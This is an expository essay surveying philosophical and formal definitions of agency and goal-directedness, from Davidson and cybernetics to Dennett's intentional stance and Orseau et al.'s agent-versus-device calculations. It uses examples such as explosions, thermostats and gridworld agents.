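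Wolfram also doubted that there is a single scale of intelligence. In transcript passages quoted by *theories with mentalistic atoms are as validly called*, he says he has "never really believed in" general intelligence in humans, and that he is smart at some things and dumb at others. According to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), he also regards the universe as smarter than he is, which makes sense if intelligence is sophisticated computation. Neither remark shows that goals are observer-relative. A decathlete's ability may vary between events, but the distance of a javelin throw still doesn't depend on who is watching.

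When Yudkowsky denied that only something with the design of a human brain could be conscious, Wolfram asked, "So where's the boundary?" The same question applies to goals. If wanting doesn't require a human brain, we need to explain what it does require, and we can't do that just by listing familiar examples.

*theories with mentalistic atoms are as validly called* answers Wolfram by defending knowledge of minds in general. We often predict what people will do by imagining ourselves in their place, and we act successfully on those predictions. The post argues that there can therefore be objective truths about minds, including which of two agents is smarter. But this heuristic is a human one, and it works because other people are so much like us. The post accepts that a superintelligence would not be much like us, and says we could predict at most that it would observe the same physical world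 and seek things useful for many goals. Yudkowsky found the same clues in the gears.

*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* suggests setting aside the question of whether a system really wants anything. We could instead pick out anything that seems to us to steer the world towards certain outcomes, and ask whether we will like those outcomes. Recognisable goals then mark what matters to us, which is enough for someone worried about extinction. It wouldn't satisfy a biologist who wanted to know whether bacteria have goals, because bacteria may have them whether or not we care about the results.

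### Interpreting strangers

The best-known argument for making recognition part of the definition comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote about how we could understand a stranger whose language we don't know. Suppose the stranger says "zub" whenever it rains. We naturally guess that "zub" means "it's raining". But if the stranger believed it was dry whenever it rained, "zub" could mean "it's dry". We have to work out both what the stranger means and what the stranger believes from the same observations.

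Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the same difficulty with values and planners, and Davidson also solves it with an assumption. We must take the stranger to be mostly right about obvious things and mostly consistent, by our own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. We can still find that the stranger is wrong about something, but only if we agree about much else. If we supposed that all of someone's beliefs about rain were false, and that they didn't even believe it is wet and falls from the sky, we would have no reason to think that those beliefs were about rain.

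In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson argues that if we can't find a way to interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to count it as having beliefs at all. He thinks this is because being open to interpretation is part of having a mind, rather than because of a practical limitation like the lack of a good dictionary.

The usual objection is that he confuses the limits of interpreters with the limits of minds. Having no reason to think a system has beliefs doesn't imply that it has none. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines a species whose members never develop beyond the mental age of a nine-year-old human. They could never understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. If they met Einstein, much of his work might look to them like pointless scribbling. We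 could be in the same position with some other species.

Davidson's partial answer is that what our most basic beliefs are about depends on what regularly causes them. Since those causes are out in the world, an interpreter who knew enough could discover them. The nine-year-olds might not understand relativity, but they could see that Einstein looked for his umbrella when it rained, which would give them good reason to think he had a mind.

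This answer is fairly convincing for creatures that share our world and deal with the same everyday objects. It is less convincing for a mind that notices things we can't detect or acts too slowly for us to follow. To cover those cases, Davidson would have to allow interpreters with other senses and much longer lives, and then the standards of interpretation need not be human ones. Interpreters would still have to assume that the mind they are interpreting is somewhat consistent and accurate, but an alien interpreter would have to assume the same about us.

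The argument also applies only to systems that have beliefs. Davidson thought that only creatures with language can have beliefs, so he would not have counted a vole or a bacterium as a thinker. But an animal without language can still direct its behaviour towards a burrow, and we can check whether it does by moving the burrow.

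## Is an explosion an agent because it reliably reaches an outcome?

Moving a vole's burrow is a physical test that requires no assumptions about what the vole believes. Several definitions of purpose generalise this test. They are based only on which outcome a system reaches, where it can start from, and what happens when something disturbs it. An explosion is a hard case for these definitions because it reaches its outcome more reliably than most animals reach theirs.

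Suppose a spark ignites a mixture of methane and air in a sealed tank. A thin flame spreads from the spark, leaving hot carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen behind. The tank ends up in nearly the same state wherever the spark was, because the final temperature and composition depend on what was in the tank at the start. If the tank bursts, the explosion also changes much of the building around it.

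We can't tell whether something is an agent from the size of its effects. Pedro (2023), in *Non-informative priors vs. Fermi Paradox and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that life and intelligence have no obvious advantage over other chain reactions that compete for energy in a random environment. If we judged systems by how much fuel they consumed, an explosion might well rank above a mouse.

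### Purpose as feedback

The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, made an early attempt to define purpose physically. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards a ship meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody made it for a purpose, because it isn't moving towards a final condition.

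They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and make the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls the system's behavior so that the difference shrinks. If the torpedo drifts to the left of the ship, signals from the ship make it turn right. In positive feedback, the output adds to the input. An explosion is an example, because burning releases heat and heat causes more burning. Nothing in the tank detects how much methane is left and adjusts the flame to match, so the explosion fails this test.

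The definition also helps explain how purposeful behaviour goes wrong. A machine that overcorrects its course will swing further each time and miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty in people with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. These patients' hands are steady at rest but swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

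However, a cup of hot coffee may also pass the test. The coffee supplies the heat it gives off, it cools faster the further it is from room temperature, and it ends up at room temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the room sends the coffee no signals, but they would then need to explain how a signal differs from any other physical influence.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) made several objections to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. One is that it defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object behaves if other things move around it. A more serious objection is that we can hardly identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. We say the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship because we know why a navy would build it. An explosion burns methane,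 raises the pressure and bursts the tank, and nothing in the physics marks one of these as the goal. Until we have chosen a goal, we can't say what counts as an error, or whether feedback reduces it.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their earlier paper. But Taylor's point about goals is good, and it also applies to later definitions.

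### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a pattern in behaviour that did not depend on signals, using two properties called plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is being able to reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence is continuing towards the same outcome after a disturbance. For example, a mammal's blood stays about 90% water because, when the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

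The explosion has both plasticity and persistence. It can start anywhere in the tank and spread by many routes, and if we put out half of the burning front, the other half will burn the remaining gas. A marble in a bowl has both properties too, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when we push it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel admitted that if these two properties were enough, almost every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

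Bedau argues that whether such a system has a goal doesn't depend on whether people take an interest in where it ends up. Organisms nobody has discovered presumably have goals, although nobody is interested in them. And a marble doesn't acquire a goal when someone bets on when it will come to rest.

Nagel instead required the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that the value of one does not fix the value of another. A marble in an ideal bowl fails this test because its position determines the force that pushes it back. The blood has two separate means of correction, the kidneys and the muscles. But Bedau points out that a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it also has two, gravity and magnetism, and adding a magnet to a pendulum surely doesn't give it a goal.

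In a later version, Nagel required the correction to come from the way a system is put together, rather than from the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If we disconnect the arms, they can spread to any width whatever the engine's speed, so the correction depends on the connection. Bedau answers that the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the marble no longer returns to the bottom if we smash the bowl. The explosion depends on its setup too, because a spark would no longer lead to burnt gas if we separated the methane from the oxygen.

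Bedau blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without mentioning value. We can easily say why the right amount of water is good for a mammal, but using up its fuel does an explosion no good, since the explosion ends when the fuel does. This is a promising way to tell the two apart, but it requires an account of what it means for something to be good for a system, perhaps one based on self-maintenance.

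### A small target from many starting points

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) counts the marble as an optimising system, which it defines as a system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. Physicists call this target set an attractor.

One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we change the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Another is a building site sealed in a chamber with workers, food, materials and plans. If we remove a wall at night, the workers replace it the next day.

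Billiard balls fail the test because moving one while they roll changes where they all stop. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push, and a planet would fail for the same reason. (Flint later gives a satellite as an example of an attractor, which seems to be a slip.) A bottle cap fails because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

The explosion seems to pass this test easily. If we divide the gas into 1,000 small parcels, each either burnt or unburnt, there are 2^1000 possible patterns. Nearly all of them end with every parcel burnt, as long as something is alight and the remaining fuel is connected to it.

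But Flint wants to describe systems by the arrangement of their atoms, and under that description the explosion does not qualify as an optimising system. Burning increases entropy, which means the atoms of the hot burnt gas could be arranged and moving in far more ways than those of the cold mixture. The target set is therefore larger than the set of starting states. Flint argues similarly that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimising system, even though it is drifting towards a uniform gas.

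This reasoning also excludes the building site, because the workers turn food into waste heat and so raise the entropy of the sealed chamber as they build the house. The site passes only if we ignore the heat and look at the positions of the bricks. If we may do that, it is hard to see why we may not describe the explosion only by which parcels of gas have burnt, in which case it passes too.

Flint makes optimisation a matter of degree, which softens this result. A ball rolling into a valley can get stuck behind a barrier, but a robot that moves the ball toward the bottom can lift it over. The ball and robot together can therefore withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. An explosion can withstand a different starting point or a gust from a fan, but not much else.

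### Ten bits of burning

Yudkowsky, who had worried about how to recognise an alien machine, proposed a way to measure optimisation. *Measuring Optimization Power* ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those that rank at least as high as the actual one, and asks how likely it would be to do that well by chance:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all possible outcomes)

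The answer is in bits, and each extra bit means that the result was half as likely. If our tank has ten connected compartments, each of which can end up burnt or unburnt, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible end states. We treat these as equally likely and rank them by the number of burnt compartments. An explosion that burns every compartment scores 10 bits, because only one state in 1,024 ranks that high. If it left one compartment unburnt, eleven states would rank at least as high, and it would score about 6.5 bits.

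The explosion gets 10 bits only because we chose the ranking after finding out what explosions do. If the flame had gone out after burning compartments two, five and seven, we could have ranked that pattern first and given it 10 bits too. Yudkowsky anticipates this problem with the example of thirty coin tosses that give a random-looking string some mind might have wanted. He answers that crediting a system with preferences must shorten our description of what it will do, even after we count the words needed to state the preferences, and a ranking copied from the result doesn't shorten it.

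"It prefers burnt gas" is short, however, and it predicts the next explosion as well as the last one. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to. From "burning gas ignites the gas next to it", we can predict that the tank will burn and also that the flame will stop at a gap. He accepts that this condition depends on what the observer knows, since a sufficiently powerful mind could describe a person mechanically too.

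The score also depends on treating the end states as equally likely. A chemist who gave a fully burnt tank a 99% chance once the spark had caught would score the explosion at only about 0.01 bits. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* gives the example of space probes that land on a cloudy planet and all roll to the same few places, which is surprising until we learn that the planet has craters. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimisation, because we have to choose what to measure it against.

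Even a high score wouldn't make the explosion intelligent by Yudkowsky's standards. He defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and the explosion does well in only one.

### Is an asteroid strike optimisation?

*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid performs optimisation when it hits a planet. If optimisation means pushing the world into unlikely states, the answer seems to depend on what the observer knows. The strike would surprise someone who had never watched the sky, but astronomers might have predicted it years before. The post adds that a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Elon Musk's companies either, although many people think of him as a powerful optimiser.

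One reply to the post is that the asteroid does optimise, because there would have been no collision without it. By that standard, every cause optimises for its effect, so a dropped plate would be optimising for a broken plate.

A better reply, from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, is that the measure is how surprised we would be if we believed no optimiser was present. Learning how a system works therefore reduces our surprise without making the system any less of an optimiser. A critic answers that this still measures something about our beliefs, whereas length is a property of the object. The same critic imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first would score far more bits, though it is no harder to press.

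We can test the asteroid without relying on surprise by disturbing it. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger one. Dimorphos did not return to its old orbit. An asteroid on course for the Earth would likewise miss if we pushed it early enough, so it lacks persistence, however improbable or predictable its impact is. All observers could accept this reason for excluding the asteroid, but the explosion still passes the test.

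### Romeo and the iron filings

The best reason for not counting an explosion as an agent is much older than cybernetics. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the philosopher and psychologist William James compares Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. The filings fly straight to the magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card forever and never go round the edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way. James says the filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can keep changing his path to reach it.

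An explosion behaves more like the filings. If a wide enough band of nitrogen divides the tank, the flame reaches it, loses heat and goes out, leaving the methane on the other side unburnt. Miners' safety lamps work in a similar way, surrounding a flame with fine wire gauze that carries away so much heat that the flame can't ignite gas outside the lamp.

A flame can seem to take a detour around a steel plate when there is gas at the edges, because it burns in every direction where there is fuel, including dead ends. It would burn up to the nitrogen in the same way if there were no methane beyond. But Romeo wouldn't bother with the wall if he knew that Juliet had gone out. He might also walk away from her to fetch a ladder, whereas a flame can't leave fuel unburned now to reach more later.

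Taken literally, this test favours animals that move, since both of James's examples involve crossing a space. Plants can also pass it, though more slowly. A root that meets a stone grows along the surface and then turns downwards again, and Flint notes that a tree cut off at the base can sprout a new trunk. An organism can also change its method without moving. When yeast runs out of one sugar, it starts making the enzymes to digest another. We should therefore count any change of method, not just a change of path.

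The tester still has to choose the obstacles and how long to wait. Romeo would fail if we locked him in a cell, and a root would fail if we watched it for only an hour, so a single failure shows little. The case against the explosion is stronger because gaps, gauze and water all stop it, and we know enough about burning to see that it has no other way to reach the outcome.

### Keeping options open

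The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer tried to describe intelligent behaviour without naming any goal. In "Causal Entropic Forces" (2013), they proposed that an intelligent system acts as if a force were pushing it towards states that leave the most possible futures open:

F = T × ∇S(X, τ)

Here S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from its present state X during the next τ seconds, so S is high when many different paths are possible. The symbol ∇ means that the force points in the direction in which S increases fastest, and T sets the force's strength.

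A counter sits in a row of five squares and can stay still or move one square left or right on each turn. From the middle square, it can follow nine different two-turn paths. From an end square, it can follow only five, because the wall blocks the rest. The force would therefore push it towards the middle. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle moved to the centre of a box, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it there. In another, a disc too wide to enter a tube used a smaller disc to free a third one from inside.

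This seems to separate an explosion from a planner. A tank of methane could heat a house tonight or run a generator next month, but after an explosion it can do neither. A planner who wanted to keep options open would not light the methane. The explosion would therefore score badly because it reaches one end state every time, the same property that gave it 10 bits.

But this works only if we count futures that differ in ways we care about. If we counted every possible path of every molecule, the hot burnt gas would probably have more futures than the cold mixture, so igniting the mixture would count as intelligent. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a goal, but someone still has to choose which variables to count and how far ahead to look. Staying in bed keeps more of a student's options open over the next day than sitting an exam does, but sitting the exam probably keeps more open over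 the next ten years.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that intelligent creatures often close off options on purpose. For example, an ape that prefers grapes to cucumber takes the grapes, and people get married. They also objected that ordinary objects don't behave as the theory describes. A real pole falls over unless something works out which movements of the cart will keep it upright. In the simulations, a computer worked this out by exploring possible futures. So the formula may describe one useful strategy for a planner, though a planner that never used any of its options would achieve nothing, and the formula doesn't explain how matter comes to plan.

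### Optimisers that are not agents

If the explosion passes so many tests for optimisation, we could accept that it optimises but deny that optimisation is enough for agency. Dovetail, a research group, calls an agent a special type of optimisation process and says that, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, agents are "trying" to bring about the change. Flint similarly counts a tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. The explosion can then count as an optimisation process, as the marble does, and we don't have to adjust the definition of optimisation to get the familiar answer.

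The narrower class still needs a definition that doesn't rely on the word "trying". Altair suggests that optimisation requires only a ranking of outcomes, while agents also need to know how much better one outcome is than another. This information matters when choosing between gambles, which an explosion never has to do. For example, a system that ranks five states from A (worst) to E (best) might have to choose between two gambles: a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't settle which is better. If the steps between states are all equal, the gambles are equally good, but if E is far better than D, the second is better.

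*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) questions whether a bare ranking is enough even for optimisation. Using values to pick out agents is also difficult, because we can assign values to the outcomes of anything, as we did for the twitching robot. Altair's condition excludes the explosion only if an agent has to use the values to choose what to do. We would need to look inside a system, or test it with many gambles, to find out whether it does this.

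Flint offers another clue, which he calls retargetability. By changing a few of the robot's memory cells, we could make it push the ball to the top of the valley as reliably as it used to push the ball to the bottom. No comparably small change would make an explosion stop after burning half its fuel, or make the marble roll uphill. A tree is in between, because we would have to change the genes in all its cells to give it leaves of a different shape. But people are also hard to retarget, at least for anyone who can't talk to them, so this test may partly measure how well we understand a system's controls.

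## Is an agent whatever is best predicted by its goals?

We can often predict what people will do without knowing how their brains work. If a friend wants to catch the 8.15 train, we can predict that she will be on the platform by then. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this kind of prediction to explain what beliefs and desires are. He thought a system has them if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

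In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes two opposing positions. Realists hold that whether someone has a particular belief is an objective fact about what is inside them, like whether they have a virus. Interpretationists hold that it depends partly on who is judging, like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett wanted a position in between, in which beliefs are objective but we can detect them only by using a certain method of prediction.

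### The three stances

Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do, which he called stances. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. If we take the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and our knowledge of its circuits to work out how its voltages will change. If we take the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended and use its program to work out the move. If we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player that wants to win and predict that it will make a good move.

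The intentional stance is the quickest of the three stances but the riskiest, because it fails if the computer plays badly. To use it, we work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we take this stance all the time, sometimes even towards a thermostat, because it works.

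We can treat anything as if it had goals, but doing so doesn't always help us predict what it will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples, the first of which is a falling stone. If we throw a stone sideways at ten metres per second from a height of five metres, Newton's laws tell us that it will follow a parabola and land about ten metres away after one second. If we say instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we can predict that it will land, but we still need physics to explain why it follows a parabola, and the goal adds nothing to that explanation.

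The second example is a thermostat. We can describe it as a device that turns the heating on when the temperature falls below a set value, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature close to that value. The two descriptions are about equally simple and make much the same predictions. Even if someone holds a lit match under the sensor in a cold room, both predict that the heating will go off, provided we add to the agent description that the thermostat now believes the room is warm. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact towards which we can sensibly take the intentional stance.

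The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to the current position.

### What makes a pattern real

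In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the idea of compression to try to explain what makes such a description true as well as convenient. A bit map describes a picture completely by listing the colour of every dot. If the picture is a chessboard, we can describe it much more briefly by giving the size of the squares and the two colours. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

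Geometry Matters illustrates this with six versions of a chequered picture, each with more random noise than the last. Every version takes up 65 kilobytes as a bitmap. A compression program reduces the cleanest to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, but it cannot shrink the noisiest. The pattern therefore fades gradually until the program can find none.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A group of five cells known as a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. We could predict its position after 400 steps by calculating the state of every cell 400 times, or by moving the glider 100 squares diagonally. The second method takes much less work, but it fails if the glider hits something. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same way, because they let us predict people without tracking every cell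 in their brains.

This criterion doesn't define agency by itself, since a planet's orbit can also be described much more briefly than by listing the planet's positions. A system is an agent only if the description that works best mentions goals.

A short description also has to be useful. Dennett contrasts an object's centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost. Both are well defined, but only centres of gravity help physicists explain anything. This raises the question of who has to find a description useful, and for what.

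Another worry is that we could find a pattern in anything by labelling its states cleverly enough, as Putnam did to argue that a stone runs every program. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse proposes measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a particular pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to interpret the system that way. Putnam's labels would fail this test if the program the stone supposedly runs is long, because he has to add a new label for every new state of the stone.

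### Would Martians see us as agents?

Dennett's account seems to make agency depend on the observer's ignorance. We use the intentional stance for people because we can't calculate what all their atoms will do. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* presents this objection with Dennett's example of Martians who are extremely good at physics. They see brokers and bids as clouds of particles, and can predict days in advance what ink marks will show the closing figure of the Dow Jones index, without assuming that anyone wants anything. If we count as believers only because we can't do the physics fast enough, then being a believer is "in the eye of the beholder".

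Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The effect on the market would have been the same if he had used different words or another telephone, or if another broker had placed the order. If the Martians don't notice this, they have missed a pattern, however accurate their predictions are. Dennett adds that they would have to take the intentional stance towards themselves, since they observe, reason and make predictions.

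This is a good answer to the charge that agency depends on ignorance. Even if someone learned every detail of the broker's brain, many different movements would still amount to the same order. But one observer may prefer a short description that is right 90% of the time, and another a longer one that is right 99% of the time. Dennett accepts that two people may see different patterns in the same data and both predict successfully, without any further fact about which pattern is the real one. For a system like the thermostat, where the rival descriptions are about equally good, such a preference could decide whether it is an agent.

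### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation for a "mechanical observer", which need not think like a person. They leave out the design stance and consider only two kinds of description, devices and agents. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output, based on the system's inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for reaching it. Inverse planning, the model of how people infer goals, assumes that the system has a goal, but this calculation allows for the possibility that it has none.

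The observer doesn't know which rule a device would follow, so it gives every rule a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. It then works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each rule and takes the weighted average, Md. It does the same for the possible goals to get Mg. If it initially considers agents and devices equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent) = Mg / (Mg + Md)

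Real agents make mistakes, so an agent in this model takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε either, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1.

Suppose a triangle moves ten squares up an empty corridor towards a red balloon, with three other balloons behind the triangle. It can move in any of four directions at each step, but up is the only best move if its goal is the red balloon. When we average over ε, the probability that an agent with this goal would make ten best moves in a row is 1/11. Each balloon has a weight of 1/4, and the other three contribute almost nothing, so Mg is about 1/44.

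The device side has to learn what the triangle does when it has just moved up and faces an empty square. It gives the first move up a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6 and so on. The product, Md, is 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%.

That seems too high, because the rule "keep going" would predict the same path. The agent hypothesis scores well here because it has few unknowns beyond which balloon is the goal and the error rate, while the device hypothesis allows any turn in any situation. If we gave half of the devices' weight to "keep going", with the same unknown error rate, a device would become about twice as likely as an agent.

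### The results

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could detect only what kind of square was in front of it and which way it had last moved. These inputs have 24 combinations, which allow about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent's goal was to reach a particular balloon, so there were four possible goals.

The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln(Md) for the device description and −ln(Mg) for the agent description. A lower number means the path was more probable under that description.

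| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

To convert a row into a probability, we start with the difference between its two numbers, which is 2.47 for random moves. That path is e^2.47, or about 12, times as likely under the device description as under the agent description, so the probability of an agent is about 1/13, or 8%. The other three rows are far more decisive. The straight path to a balloon, for example, is over 900 times as likely under the agent description.

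The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent's path. A device that can see only one square ahead would be unlikely to reach a distant balloon, even by a wasteful route.

The random path lasted 100 steps. An observer who gave each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would score about 138.6, better than either score in the table. Because the calculation considers only the device and agent descriptions, the 92% probability of a device means only that the agent description is slightly worse, not that the device description is good.

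### Who chose the goals?

The most obvious human choice is the list of four goals, which all involve balloons. A sentry might walk around a building to guard it, but the calculation would classify the sentry as a device because none of the four goals explains that path. In general, a system with any other goal will look like either a device or an incompetent agent.

Orseau and colleagues also had to decide whether an agent may change its goal. In one path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to another. The device score is 64.49. An agent that must keep the same goal throughout scores 92.14, so the triangle looks like a device. If the agent may switch goals, its score falls to 30.30 and the triangle looks like an agent. Allowing the switch is sensible because people do change their minds, but it reverses the result.

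We could try to avoid choosing lists by including every device and every goal that a computer program can describe. Orseau and colleagues discuss this version, which gives longer programs less weight, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, and so also depends on a reference machine. Another difficulty is that some program can take any goal, plan how to reach it and produce the necessary actions. Combining this program with a goal gives a rule for producing outputs, which is a device.

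Suppose the planning program is 1,000 bits long. Redescribing an agent as a device then adds at most about 1,000 bits, no matter how long we watch it. Further evidence therefore can't raise the odds in favour of an agent beyond a limit set only by the length of that program on a particular machine.

A natural response is to penalise descriptions for computing time as well as length. Planning takes a lot of computation, so a device description that reproduces an agent's planning would be heavily penalised. But the agent description isn't penalised for its planning, and Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving a 20-bit goal a weight of 2^−40 (about a trillionth) rather than 2^−20 (about a millionth). They don't derive this penalty, and a different one could change the result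 for a borderline system.

Orseau and colleagues call their formalisation "mostly non-anthropocentric". This is a fair description of the formula, which mentions no human trait and doesn't require a human observer. But before using it, someone must choose the goals, the devices, the weights and how heavily to penalise computation. Orseau and colleagues say that the results are observer-relative, and in their experiments people supplied the observer's assumptions. An alien could use the same formula with different assumptions and disagree with us about whether the sentry is an agent.

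### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a system's physical states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions, rather than which description predicts best. They assume we already know exactly how the system works, so the answer can't depend on our ignorance, and Dennett's Martians could use the test as well as we could.

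A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone has to choose actions to earn rewards but can't observe everything that matters. A doctor choosing a treatment from a patient's symptoms faces such a problem. To interpret a system as solving a POMDP, we match each of its internal states to a belief about the hidden facts. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions.

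- When an input changes the system's state, the new state matches the belief that Bayes' rule would give.
- Every output is the best action, given the current belief.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with the problem it is interpreted as solving. The hidden facts and rewards in that problem need not exist outside the interpretation, so a system can have consistent beliefs that are completely wrong.

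Their example is a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. We interpret this number as the machine's probability that a hidden switch is in position 1 rather than position 2. The machine outputs 1 if its state is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Earlier work had shown that this is the best policy for this problem.

Suppose the machine's state is 0.5, so it outputs 2. In the imagined problem, the switch then has a 45% chance of ending up in position 1. The machine now receives input 1, which is 90% likely if the switch is in position 1 and 40% likely if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of position 1 should become 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.22), or 0.648. The machine's mechanical rule also changes its state from 0.5 to 0.648.

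Biehl and Virgo's main result is that, in any consistent interpretation, the beliefs change exactly as they do in the standard solution to the problem, so the system's outputs are the best actions in the usual sense. Biehl and Virgo don't estimate how many systems can pass this test, but any machine without randomness can pass easily. For example, we can interpret a traffic light with a fixed cycle as always knowing its stage in the cycle and earning a reward for showing the colour it does show at that stage. A machine that tossed a coin to decide each output would fail, because the same belief would have to lead to two different best actions.

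### Everything passes

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs and goals to a system based on its behaviour, not its internal states. They imagine an observer who knows how the system would respond to any inputs. The observer invents a "teleo-environment", an imaginary world that responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't detect. The observer may attribute this world to the system as its beliefs and goal if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce the signal at least once.

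If the goal is to succeed "at least once", a system that can't tell whether it has already succeeded should act as if it hasn't. Suppose the first step brings success nine times out of ten. After a success, the system would have to do A to succeed again, and after a failure it would have to do B to succeed at all. A is more likely to bring success on the second step, but B guarantees at least one success, so the system should do B.

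McGregor and colleagues prove that, in general, if we may attribute certain beliefs and a goal to a system now, we may still do so after its next action and input. This requires updating the beliefs by Bayes' rule and assuming that the system has not yet achieved its goal. They call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering".

They also show that every system has at least one interpretation. An imaginary world in which success is impossible always provides one, because it permits any behaviour, just as the empty goal does.

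A stricter test would require the system's behaviour to be better than any alternative. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues say that an imaginary world specifies a behaviour if no other behaviour would do as well in it. Their main result is that a behaviour is specified by some world if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

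The proof that every deterministic system passes relies on a world designed around that system's actual behaviour. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success if all its actions so far have matched that behaviour. After a single different action, it can never succeed. The actual system is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other behaviour has some chance of never succeeding. This is much like the function that gave Shah's twitching robot the highest score for every twitch.

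Random behaviour can also pass the test if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. Imagine a driver with no memory on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to take the second one. If the driver always turns off, they take the first exit, and if they always continue, they never leave. If they turn off with probability p at each exit, they succeed with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is 1/2. Among drivers without memory, the single best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit.

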